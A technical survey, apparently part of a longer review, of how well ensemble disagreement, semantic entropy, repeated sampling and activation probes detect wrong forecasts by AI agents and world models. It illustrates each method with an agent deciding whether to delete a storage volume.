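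The disagreement was much smaller than the actual errors. If it were the standard deviation of a normally distributed error, 68% of errors would fall within it. In the released model, 16% did after one step and 4.6% after 100. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps. A larger λ could correct for this if the factor were constant, but the factor grows with the number of steps. Part of the growth occurs because the released code feeds the predictors' average back to all of them at each step, which keeps their differences from building up. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, the share of errors within the disagreement at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

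Singh also tried a separate multiplier for each number of steps, fitted on nine recordings and tested on the tenth. For the released model, this brought coverage at one standard deviation close to 68%. But at two standard deviations and 100 steps, coverage was 84% instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a bell curve. Those errors matter most to an agent trying to avoid damage. The multipliers were also less reliable for Singh's own models on unseen recordings.

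The penalty that Yu and colleagues preferred, which uses each predictor's own estimate of its variance σ², would have failed in RWM-U. The released training code minimises an expected loss of (μ − y)² + σ², where μ is the prediction and y the outcome. This loss is always lowest when σ is zero, whatever the true noise. In the released model, σ was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. The flaw did no harm in RWM-U, whose penalty uses disagreement instead, but a developer who replaced disagreement with σ would have had almost no penalty.

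Singh's results come from one robot, one gait and one small dataset, and Singh trained no policy, so the effect of wrongly scaled disagreement on a real robot remains unknown. In the storage example, an agent could still choose the right action if disagreement was too small but still larger where errors were larger, but if it used the same numbers as error bounds, its errors would exceed them far more often than it expected.

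### Disagreement about image features

Many newer robot world models work from camera images instead of body readings. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) describes one common design, in which developers freeze a pretrained image encoder and train only a small predictor of the next latent state. The planner searches for actions whose predicted result best matches an image of the goal. A developer can build an ensemble with little extra compute by training several small predictors on the same encoder.

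Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five such predictors on the half-cheetah. The rank correlation between disagreement and error in the predicted features was 0.678 when situations and actions came from a policy performing the task, but 0.027, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they came from random behaviour. A further experiment varied the starting situation and the planned actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from normal task behaviour. Disagreement is therefore a weaker sign of error for unusual plans, which are the ones an agent most needs to be warned about.

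Disagreement does track error in some other latent world models. Vakalis tested three separately trained models from each of two other families, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, and found correlations of 0.776 and 0.417, respectively, between disagreement and error in the predicted end state. The tests covered a range of situations and actions on the same task. Adding a measure of distance from the training data to the disagreement score slightly improved the ranking for the frozen-encoder models but slightly worsened it for the other two families, so a correction tuned on one kind of model may not suit another.

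Even a good correlation with feature error may not be enough for planning. *Nothing to Disagree About* points out that feature error is useful for checking whether an ensemble predicts its own training loss, but that a planner needs something else. Another of Vakalis's experiments used a simple readout to recover the robot's speed from the latent states, and tested how well the predicted states captured an action's effect on that speed. The readout explained about 39% of the variation in the effect with latent states from real images, but at most 6% with states from the five predictors, because all five shrank the effect towards zero. Comparing the predictors with one another would not reveal an error they all share.

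### Cheaper substitutes

A full ensemble of five world models has five times as many parameters as a single model. The simplest way to reduce that number is to train one large model with several small prediction heads. RWM-U does this with five heads, and 89% of the parameters each predictor uses are shared by all five. The heads can disagree only on the basis of information that the shared part passes to them. If the shared part discards signs that a floor is slippery, all five heads will probably predict a normal step.

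Singh measured the possible drawbacks of sharing components by training fully separate models. At 100 steps, the gap between error and disagreement was smaller by a factor of 1.8 than with shared models, and coverage was six percentage points higher. The separate models had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so their extra capacity may explain some of the improvement. Their errors were still larger than their disagreement implied.

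Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, also use an ensemble of lightweight predictors. Their agent explores regions of high disagreement while gathering data, and they exclude imagined rollouts with high disagreement from the data used to train its policy. They report better results than earlier methods on driving, robot control and video games. These results are indirect evidence about whether disagreement reveals prediction errors, since the extra exploration may account for some of the gain.

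A single world model can also provide an uncertainty signal if the agent has a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a state. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2022) compares the value function's direct estimate with estimates that first run the world model for one or more steps. Suppose the value function estimates that the current state is worth $50 in future savings. The world model predicts that the first step saves $10 and leads to a state that the value function estimates is worth $30, for a total of $40. With a second step, which saves $5 and leads to a state worth $5, the total is $10 + $5 + $5 = $20. If the model and the value function were both correct, the three totals would match, apart from chance. Their standard deviation, about $12, is the uncertainty signal.

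Filos and colleagues tested this on five video games with computer-generated levels. Inconsistency was low on levels that the agent had trained on and higher on new ones, and it fell on the new levels as the number of training levels grew. The signal has an advantage over feature disagreement because it ignores details that do not affect reward. But the model and the value function can be consistent with each other and both wrong. This seems most likely in agents such as Dreamer, which train the value function entirely on the model's own rollouts. If the model leaves out the backup job, the value function will leave it out too.

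### Ensembles of language world models

An ensemble of five language world models would need about five times the memory of one model, five times the computing for each prediction, and five training runs. Most developers can't afford to pre-train each member from different starting weights, so the members would probably start from the same pre-trained model and differ only in their later training. They would then have much in common, as heads on a shared model do. Disagreement is also harder to compute because the predictions are text, and grouping them by meaning usually takes another model. Using language models from several companies would avoid the training costs, but not the cost of running them all.

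Published examples of such ensembles appear to be rare. Developers have generally relied on signals from a single model, such as the first-token probability in the system that predicts the output of machine-learning programs. When Ko and colleagues sorted predictions for unseen programs into five bands by this probability, every part of the prediction matched the real run more often in the higher bands. This is useful evidence that the probability can rank predictions by how likely they are to be correct. But like any single model's confidence, it doesn't show whether a separately trained model would make a different prediction.

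*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) questions whether agents should look for uncertainty in simulated futures. In its example, a car is about to change lanes without a view of its blind spot, and a world model may simulate only futures in which the lane is clear. Differences among simulated futures can also reflect both ignorance and chance. The paper proposes a separate model of what the agent believes about the current state, which the agent can query before deciding whether to look. It also warns that simulation may take many samples and still miss unlikely outcomes. If five language world models each gave a failed backup a 5% chance and independently sampled one future, all five would omit the failure 77% of the time.

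## Does sampling a language model repeatedly expose a wrong forecast?

Running five language world models takes a lot of compute, but a developer can instead ask one model the same question ten times. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so its answers can differ from run to run. If ten forecasts of the same action contradict each other, some of them must be wrong. But repeated sampling can't detect an error that the model makes every time, because a few samples show only the answers to which the model already gives substantial probability.

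### Semantic entropy

The usual measure of this disagreement is semantic entropy, the spread of a model's repeated answers over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the standard version from a 2023 paper by three of the same researchers. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with only the random seed changing. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
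2. A second language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other in the context of the question.
3. The method computes −Σ p ln p over the groups, where p is the share of answers in each group.

The full version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Counting the answers worked about as well and doesn't require those probabilities.

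Suppose a developer asks a language world model ten times what will happen if the agent deletes an idle storage volume. Six forecasts state that nothing depends on the volume, three that a scheduled job will fail, and one that stored data will be lost. The semantic entropy is:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and is about 1.44 bits. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30 nats. An agent that investigated whenever the entropy exceeded 0.5 nats would query the backup scheduler in this case and find the monthly job.

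Now suppose the agent forecasts all ten times that nothing depends on the volume. The entropy is 0, the lowest possible score, so the agent deletes the volume and the backup files with it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and school mathematics. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning. Those models are now old, but Ma and colleagues, who proposed the logit score described earlier, measured AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77 for semantic entropy on two models from 2025.

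Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They explicitly exclude misconceptions that a model learned in training and repeats consistently.

### Grouping forecasts by their effects

The score depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model sometimes gave the full date a television service launched and sometimes only the year. The method treated this as disagreement and flagged a correct answer. Forecasts of computer output contain many such details, including timestamps and process numbers.

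Entailment between sentences is also a poor way to compare actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that two different database queries may return the same result, while the same call to an online service may have different results after the environment changes. For forecasts, the relevant comparison is between their predicted effects on the environment. A developer could have the model end each forecast with a short record of which jobs will fail, which data will disappear and whether anyone can restore it, then group the forecasts by those records.

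Some language world models already leave out irrelevant detail. The model that Ko and colleagues trained names the type of error first, so two descriptions of the same crash fall into the same class. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict the meaning of the next state instead of its exact text. In a simulated household, its predictions omit objects' ID numbers.

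The next table shows scores for the ten storage forecasts under four ways of grouping them. It assumes that all ten are worded differently and that one of the three forecasts of a failed job specifies the monthly backup. That forecast entails "a scheduled job will fail", but the reverse is not true, so grouping by strict entailment puts the two in separate groups.

| Grouping | Size of groups | Entropy (nats) |
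|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |
| Entailment in both directions | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 1.09 |
| Predicted effect | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Harm or no harm | 6, 4 | 0.67 |

A language model can also judge whether two outcomes are equivalent. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) used such a judge in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* to compare complete runs of an agent, and checked 1,365 of its comparisons against the final state of a database. The judge correctly labelled 93% of the truly equivalent pairs, but 12% of the pairs it labelled equivalent were not. Such a false match could group a harmless outcome with a harmful one.

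Even with perfect grouping, semantic entropy doesn't measure how much a disagreement matters. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of semantic entropy as a guide for training models, and it applies equally to forecasts. The entropy is 0.33 nats if nine forecasts predict no damage and one predicts permanent data loss, but 0.69 nats if five predict that an empty folder will remain and five that it will disappear. An agent should therefore also investigate any single forecast of lasting damage, whatever the entropy.

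### Errors that repeat

A model can be certain of a wrong answer even when it can answer the question correctly. To find such errors, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then put each question in a slightly different setting, such as a request from a child working on a school project, and kept the cases where the model answered wrongly. They measured the model's certainty by the probability of its first token, the gap in probability between its two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy.

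For each measure, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from correct ones. That threshold still classed between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers as certain. These errors also tended to recur. When semantic entropy was the measure, one Llama model's certain errors in two different settings overlapped by 17%, compared with 3% for randomly chosen errors. The models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading models. However, the larger of two Gemma models was at least as certain of its errors as the smaller one.

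In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters. They counted how often the model had given at least 20% probability to first tokens that fit the correct answer. Among models trained to follow instructions, the smallest had done so for 16% of their wrong answers and the largest for 41 to 47%.

Sampling might expose some of these errors. If the correct answer has a 20% probability, ten independent samples will include it at least once 89% of the time. But in about four-fifths of the cases, the model chose a first token that fit the correct answer and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The complete correct answer may have had a much lower probability than its first token, so more samples might not produce it.

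Agents also repeat their mistakes. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares repeated runs of four models and finds that consistent behaviour generally accompanies correct answers. On the hard tasks, however, the scoring program marked 52 of 61 consistent cases as wrong. An annotator attributed about 30% of these to differences in wording that the program missed, and the rest were real errors.

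### Using the raw scores

The logit score from Ma and colleagues, called Semantic Energy, is meant for cases where all the answers agree and semantic entropy is zero. It uses the same sampling and grouping, but replaces the entropy with a score for each group:

energy = (1/n) × sum over the answers in the group of the average of −z over each answer's tokens

Here n is the number of samples and z is the logit, or raw score, of each token the model chose. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with logits of 12 and 9 on one question, and 5 and 2 on another. The probabilities are 95% and 5% on both questions because they depend only on the difference between the logits. But the first token's energy is −12 on the first question and −5 on the second, and the method treats lower energy as a sign of greater reliability.

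Across all questions, Semantic Energy raised the AUROC by 3 to 6 percentage points over semantic entropy. But when every answer to a question had the same meaning, Semantic Energy was still too weak for a safety check, because a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct answers would also have accepted 80 to 88% of the wrong ones.

The theory behind the Semantic Energy score is also uncertain. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the standard training loss, so training does not directly determine the overall level of the logits, which the score relies on. A developer would have to test the score separately on each model, which requires access to the logits.

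### Temperature, number of samples and wording

Drawing more samples increases the chance of seeing a rare outcome, but only slowly. Five sampled futures would usually omit the failed backup, which has a 5% chance of happening. A developer would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Temperature changes how often unlikely answers appear. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its original probabilities. Suppose a forecast depends on one token, and those probabilities are 95% for "nothing breaks" and 5% for "job fails". At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "job fails" drops to 0.3%, and at 2 it rises to 19%. A higher temperature therefore makes the alternative appear in fewer samples, but it also creates more disagreement about correct forecasts. When each forecast is a choice between two tokens, changing the temperature never changes which forecast is more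 uncertain.

Common sampling settings can hide rare outcomes entirely. Farquhar and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. In the example above, "nothing breaks" has more than 90% by itself, so "job fails" would never appear, however many samples the developer drew. Farquhar and colleagues found that such settings made little difference to their results on factual questions. The settings could matter much more when an agent is trying to predict rare damage.

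Rewording the question can reveal errors that repeating it does not. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues took questions that two models had answered wrongly and tried other wordings, instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. At least one variant produced the correct answer for 62% of the questions. For 36%, the model gave a confident wrong answer every time. About ten rewordings were enough to classify most questions reliably. Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors confabulations, which is almost the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word.

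For a typical question where rewording could correct the model's answer, only 13 to 17% of the rewordings did so. An agent that took a majority vote would usually still be wrong, but it could treat the disagreement among answers as a reason to investigate.

An even simpler change was to tell the model it could answer "I don't know". The share of persistent confident errors fell from 36% to 4%, and the share of questions on which the model expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50% of the remaining confident errors, although results varied widely between detectors.

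In the storage example, the model has never read the backup schedule, and rewording the prompt cannot supply it. But if the prompt allows the answer "I cannot tell without the schedule", the model might give that answer instead of repeating the same wrong forecast ten times, and that would be a reason to look up the schedule.

### Tests on agents' actions

Most tests of sampling on agents compare what the agent does in repeated runs, rather than what it predicts. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran three models ten times on each task in a simulated household, a set of apps and an online shop. It first applied semantic entropy to whole sequences of actions, so a single extra action made two runs count as different. The average AUROC for predicting which tasks the agent would usually complete was only 0.632, and the result on the app tasks was close to chance.

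The paper's method compares actions only when the agent is in the same situation. In one household task, five runs began by looking around and five by walking to a counter. In 20 of the 45 possible pairs, both runs made the same choice, so the agreement score was 0.44. The method averages these scores over all the situations, giving more weight to situations that more runs reached. Its AUROC was 0.811, compared with 0.769 for asking the agent how confident it was.

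The details of an action can matter as much as its type. The AUROC fell to 0.794 when the researchers compared only action names and ignored details such as the destination of a "go to" command. For an agent that deletes storage, the equivalent detail is which volume it deletes. The method did worst in the online shop, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.72. Some tasks there failed in every run even though the agent behaved very consistently.

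These tests require an environment that the developer can reset. An agent on a live system can't delete a volume ten times to compare the results, so it can resample only its forecasts or its next action. Bouchard and Chauhan resampled GPT-4o-mini's next action on airline bookings while keeping the conversation fixed. They found an AUROC of at most 0.588 for predicting whether the whole task would succeed, and suggest that complete runs contain additional information because small differences lead to different later events.

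Complete runs can also differ because of chance in the environment. The simulated customers in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests could reply differently each time, so some of the disagreement between runs came from the customers, not from the agent's uncertainty.

### What sampling costs

Token probabilities come with the original answer, while every extra sample requires another run. Bouchard and Chauhan compared signals based on token probabilities with signals based on repeated sampling, using five models and four sets of tasks. For each kind of signal, the table shows the best score on each combination of model and task set, averaged over the combinations.

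| Signal | Extra runs of the agent | Other extra calls per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.628 |
| Asking the model to judge its own run | 0 | 1 | 0.691 |
| Comparing actions across runs | 3 | 0 | 0.705 |
| Comparing final messages | 3 | 6 | 0.603 |
| Judging whether outcomes match | 3 | 3 | 0.686 |

Comparing actions did better than token probabilities but took about four times as many runs. Asking the model to judge its own run gave most of that improvement with one extra call. The table probably overstates how well token probabilities work, because Bouchard and Chauhan tried many ways of combining them and nobody would know in advance which would work. Across all their tests, 91 of 240 results for token probabilities were worse than chance.

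The comparison doesn't give each method the same amount of compute, so it can't show which is best for a given amount. Farquhar and colleagues come closer to an equal comparison, since they calculate both semantic entropy and entropy without grouping from ten answers. Grouping the answers by meaning raises AUROC by about 0.10, but it requires extra calls to compare them. Researchers have also trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from a model's activations in a single pass, without repeated sampling.

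Sampling may be unnecessary when the possible outcomes form a short list. Ko and colleagues' model gives a probability for every type of error in one pass, so a developer can compute the entropy directly. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) does the same for an agent with 17 possible actions. The paper notes that the agent can behave incorrectly even when the distribution is concentrated on one action.

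Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, worked out when sampling saves money. In their system, a small model answers each question k times, and a large model takes over for the share r of questions on which the answers disagree most. If the large model costs γ times as much per answer as the small one, the average cost per question is k + rγ. Always using the large model costs γ. Sampling is therefore cheaper only when:

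γ > k / (1 − r)

Sampling a small model ten times per question and passing a tenth of the questions to a large model is cheaper than using the large model for every question only if each call to the large model costs more than 11.1 times as much as a call to the small one.

They also recommend comparing any signal with a rule that needs no sampling. On school mathematics problems, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. On a set of generated arithmetic problems, where semantic entropy also seemed to work well, a rule based only on the number of digits and operations in the question did just as well.

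The same formula applies to an agent that can check a forecast against the real environment. Running a machine-learning program may take thousands of times as much compute as predicting its output, so ten forecasts could be worthwhile if they avoid enough runs. Sampling saves nothing when the check takes less compute than a single forecast, as querying a backup scheduler may.

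## Do a model's internal activations show that its forecast is wrong?

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token, and estimates the chance that a forecast is wrong. It needs only one forecast. Sampling ten forecasts takes about ten times as much compute, and it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, because all ten agree. On a test built from common misconceptions, probes detected confident errors that semantic entropy barely detected. Results on agents are weaker, and much of the probes' apparent skill there may come from recognising difficult tasks. Probes also often fail on kinds of question that were not in their training data.

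### Training a probe

Suppose a developer wants a probe for the agent that deletes idle storage volumes. The method has four steps:

1. Each time the agent forecasts the result of a deletion, the developer saves the activations at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the forecast. This gives a list of numbers, h, often several thousand long.
2. When the real outcome becomes clear, the developer labels the forecast right or wrong.
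3. The developer fits a list of weights w and a number b so that p(wrong) = σ(w · h + b) matches the labels as closely as possible. Here w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability.
4. The developer tests the probe on forecasts left out of training. These should concern different volumes, or the probe could score well just by recognising volumes from its training data.

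If h had only two numbers, 2 and −1, the weights were 0.8 and −0.5, and b were −1, the total would be 1.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.1, and the probe would estimate a 75% chance that the forecast is wrong.

The best layer is usually somewhere in the middle of the network. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) found that probes on the first layer were almost always the weakest and that results declined slightly at the last layer. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models. The best layer was between 46% and 75% of the way through the network in every model except the smallest, where the last layer was best.

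A developer with few labels can use an even simpler classifier. Cho and colleagues reduced the activations to two to eight dimensions, averaged them separately for correct and incorrect answers, and checked which average a new answer's activations were closer to. The classifier's AUROC was within 0.02 of a trained probe's. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90% of the AUROC obtained with the full dataset.

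### Why reading activations costs so little

A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model already computes when it makes a forecast. A probe on 3,584 activations adds about 7,000 arithmetic operations in total, while a model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion for every token it generates. Sampling ten forecasts of 200 tokens each means generating 2,000 tokens, which takes roughly 28 trillion operations.

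The developer can save more computation by probing the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, as *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) does. If the probe predicts that the forecast will be wrong, the agent can skip the forecast and query the backup scheduler. But these activations can only show whether the model tends to fail on this kind of question, not whether this particular forecast went wrong.

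Probes also require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an online service generally do not provide. With open models, the obstacle is practical. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Doomed from the Start* that vLLM, a common program for running language models, can export activations only by writing them to shared storage with one of its speed optimisations turned off.

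### Confident errors on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Cho and colleagues gave language models a correct and an incorrect answer to each question and trained probes to tell the two answers apart. The table compares the AUROC of the probes, semantic entropy, and the models' own estimates of the probability that an answer is true.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Model's own estimate | Probe |
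|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Sampling misses a misconception that the model repeats every time. A probe learns from labels that mark the truth, so it can pick up any pattern in the activations that separates misconceptions from facts, even if that pattern has little effect on the output. Cho and colleagues found that the pattern their probe learned does have some effect. Pushing Qwen2-7B's activations along the probe's direction lowered its error rate on the test questions from 56% to 52%, and pushing them the opposite way raised it to 61%. Pushing them in random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point.

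The comparison probably overstates the probes' advantage. Semantic entropy normally gives one score per question, so it cannot rank a question's incorrect answer above its correct one. The models also did not write the answers, whereas an agent would write its own. On three ordinary question sets, Qwen2-7B's own estimate (0.93 to 0.95) was about as good as a classifier that used its activations (0.91 to 0.97). The probes' advantage seems limited to questions where the model is confidently wrong.

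A probe also can't recover a fact the model never received. If the agent has not read the backup schedule, its activations do not contain the monthly job. They may still differ between forecasts made with and without a schedule, and a probe trained on real outcomes could learn that forecasts made without one fail more often.

### Probes that predict semantic entropy

Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes in 2024 to avoid using labelled outcomes, and to avoid repeated sampling after training. The developer samples many answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy, and trains a probe to predict from the model's activations whether it will be high or low. The trained probe then needs only one pass through the model for each new question.

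A probe's training labels limit what it can detect. If the model always repeats the same wrong forecast, a semantic entropy probe is trained on the label "low uncertainty" for that forecast, so even a perfect probe would predict low uncertainty and miss the error.

The probes also lose some of the information that sampling gives. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on three sets of factual questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes' AUROCs for detecting wrong answers were 0.67, 0.54 and 0.70, compared with 0.79, 0.65 and 0.71 for semantic entropy computed from real samples. Adding a prediction of how much doubt the model's wording would express raised the probes' AUROCs to 0.74, 0.57 and 0.75, still in a single pass. This helps because the model words some wrong answers confidently even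 though its samples vary.

### Tool calls, code edits and failed tasks

An agent acts by calling tools, so a wrong call can do damage directly. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) removed the correct call from recorded conversations and had a model fill it in. They labelled the new call wrong if its tool or arguments differed from the original. To detect wrong calls, they used a probe, a small neural network that takes the model's last-layer activations at the tool's name, its arguments and the closing bracket. They compared the probe with a method that samples the call three times and checks whether the results match.

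| Model | Wrong calls the probe caught | Probe alarms that were correct | Wrong calls sampling caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 86% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen-7B | 62% | 34% | 45% |

Nearly all of the calls that sampling flagged as wrong were wrong. The probe's overall accuracy of 73 to 86% makes it look better than these results do. On Qwen-7B its accuracy was 74%, but a rule that accepted every call would have scored 83%. The comparison with sampling is rough because the reported figures for Llama imply that the share of wrong calls differed between the two tests.

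Silva and colleagues came closer to predicting consequences. They recorded 22,714 runs by two coding agents and tested the program after every edit. Linear probes on the agents' activations predicted whether the program passed all its tests (AUROC up to 0.83) and whether it failed a test that had passed at the start (AUROC up to 0.75). The second prediction is similar to predicting whether deleting a volume will break a working job. The agents did not have to state a forecast, so the probes detect broken programs rather than wrong predictions. But if an agent forecast that nothing would break and the probe predicted a failure, that would be a reason to run the tests.

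The probes also predicted the state of the program up to about 25 steps later better than chance. However, the median run had only two edits in 52 steps, so many of the future programs may have been identical to the current one, which would make them easier to predict.

Other probes predict whether a whole task will fail. Ruan and colleagues tested three small models on a text-based crafting game and a simulated online shop. After one round, the probes' AUROC was up to 0.86 in the game, but in the shop some models were predictable only after two or three rounds. They then used the probes to stop runs that seemed certain to fail. With thresholds chosen to keep 90% of the runs that would have succeeded, this saved 25 to 60% of the generated tokens. Predictors based only on behaviour, such as token probabilities and error messages, saved less.

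There appear to be few published probes for the next-state predictions of language world models. For models that predict latent states, *MEND* (2026) proposes a detector that scores whether the environment could reach the predicted state. It distinguishes states that no action could produce, such as an agent standing on the far side of a wall it has just walked into, from states that some other action could produce. The backup forecast, "All jobs succeed", would be an error of the second kind, because that state is possible if the agent leaves the volume alone but not if it deletes the volume.

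### Does the probe only recognise difficult tasks?

A signal can predict failure well without any information about the run in progress. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two coding tasks, each attempted ten times. The agent fails the easier task once and the harder one nine times. A score that simply gives each run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90:

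- There are 10 failed and 10 successful runs, which make 100 pairs.
- In 81 pairs, the failed run is from the harder task and the successful one from the easier task, so the score ranks them correctly. In 1 pair it is the other way round.
- In the other 18 pairs, both runs are from the same task and have the same score, so each pair counts as half.
- The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90.

This score has an AUROC of 0.5 when only runs of the same task are compared. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied that test to probes on runs from Silva and colleagues' dataset, which has ten attempts at each task. The probes read the activations after one to ten turns and predicted whether the run would eventually succeed. Their average AUROC within a task was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, the data were sufficient to rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not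 one of 0.53. These probes predicted the final result, not the current state of the program, so the finding doesn't refute Silva and colleagues' result. Applying the same test to Silva and colleagues' probes would show how much of the 0.83 comes from task difficulty.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. A probe that read a model's activations after four tokens of an answer predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, but 0.496 among answers to the same problem. Bulut also points out that when a test has only one attempt per problem, AUROC compares correct and incorrect attempts only across different problems, so even a very high value cannot show that the probe detects anything about the attempt. Difficulty is easy to read from activations. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) used them to separate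 the easiest level of mathematics problems from the hardest with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. A probe picked the correct answer from pairs of answers to the same question with an AUROC of 0.740, although with only 73 pairs the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.83. The probe may partly be detecting timing, because in a second set of pairs the correct answer usually reached its conclusion later. The objection also doesn't apply to the TruthfulQA result, since each question there supplies both a correct and an incorrect answer.

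How much this matters depends on what the agent does with the score. If the agent only decides whether to query the scheduler before a deletion, a probe that identifies the kinds of volume for which forecasts often fail is useful. But a probe that measures only difficulty would give two plans for the same volume the same score, so it could not help the agent choose between them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a similar contrast when they replayed recorded runs with a fixed token budget. With one model and a tight budget, the agent solved 162 tasks when it chose them by estimated success rate and token use, compared with 53 when it took them in order. Stopping bad runs early, which requires information about the run itself, would have helped only if the estimates had reached a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

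Failures may be harder to predict in stronger models. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failures from the behaviour of 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5, or worse than chance, for the two strongest.

### Transfer to new domains

A probe that works on one set of questions can fail completely on another. The table shows Cho and colleagues' results for four models. The last two columns give the average AUROC on three question sets covering science, common sense and fact-checking.

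| Model | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on other sets | Trained on several sets, tested on a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

On another dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rate wrong answers as safer than correct ones. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The activations therefore contained information about which answers were wrong, but in a direction almost perpendicular to the one the TruthfulQA probes had learned. Training on several datasets at once helps find a direction they share.

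Results also differ between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on each of three question sets and tested them on the other two. On Llama, the probes beat always guessing the more common label by 18.9 percentage points within the same question set and by 15.2 points on the other sets. On Gemma and Qwen, probes tested on the other sets were less accurate on average than always guessing the more common label.

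Probes transfer better between similar tasks. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained small neural-network probes on school mathematics and tested them on olympiad problems, then did the reverse. The probes trained on school mathematics did almost as well on olympiad problems as probes trained on those problems. Performance dropped slightly more in the reverse direction, but both sets of transferred probes beat every other method in the comparison. Silva and colleagues' probes transferred between two sets of coding tasks, and *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also found that probes for correct code stayed well above chance on unfamiliar programming tasks. None of these studies tested transfer between tasks as different as editing code and deleting storage.

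Some probes may fail to transfer because they are linear. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) found that a small neural network detected signs of correctness that carried over to other datasets and that a single linear direction missed. Compressing the activations harmed transfer much more than it harmed results on the original dataset, so a developer who tests only on familiar questions would not notice the loss. Linear probes can also be too simple for models that reason at length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a linear probe on one such model had an AUROC of 0.64, and a neural network had 0.76.

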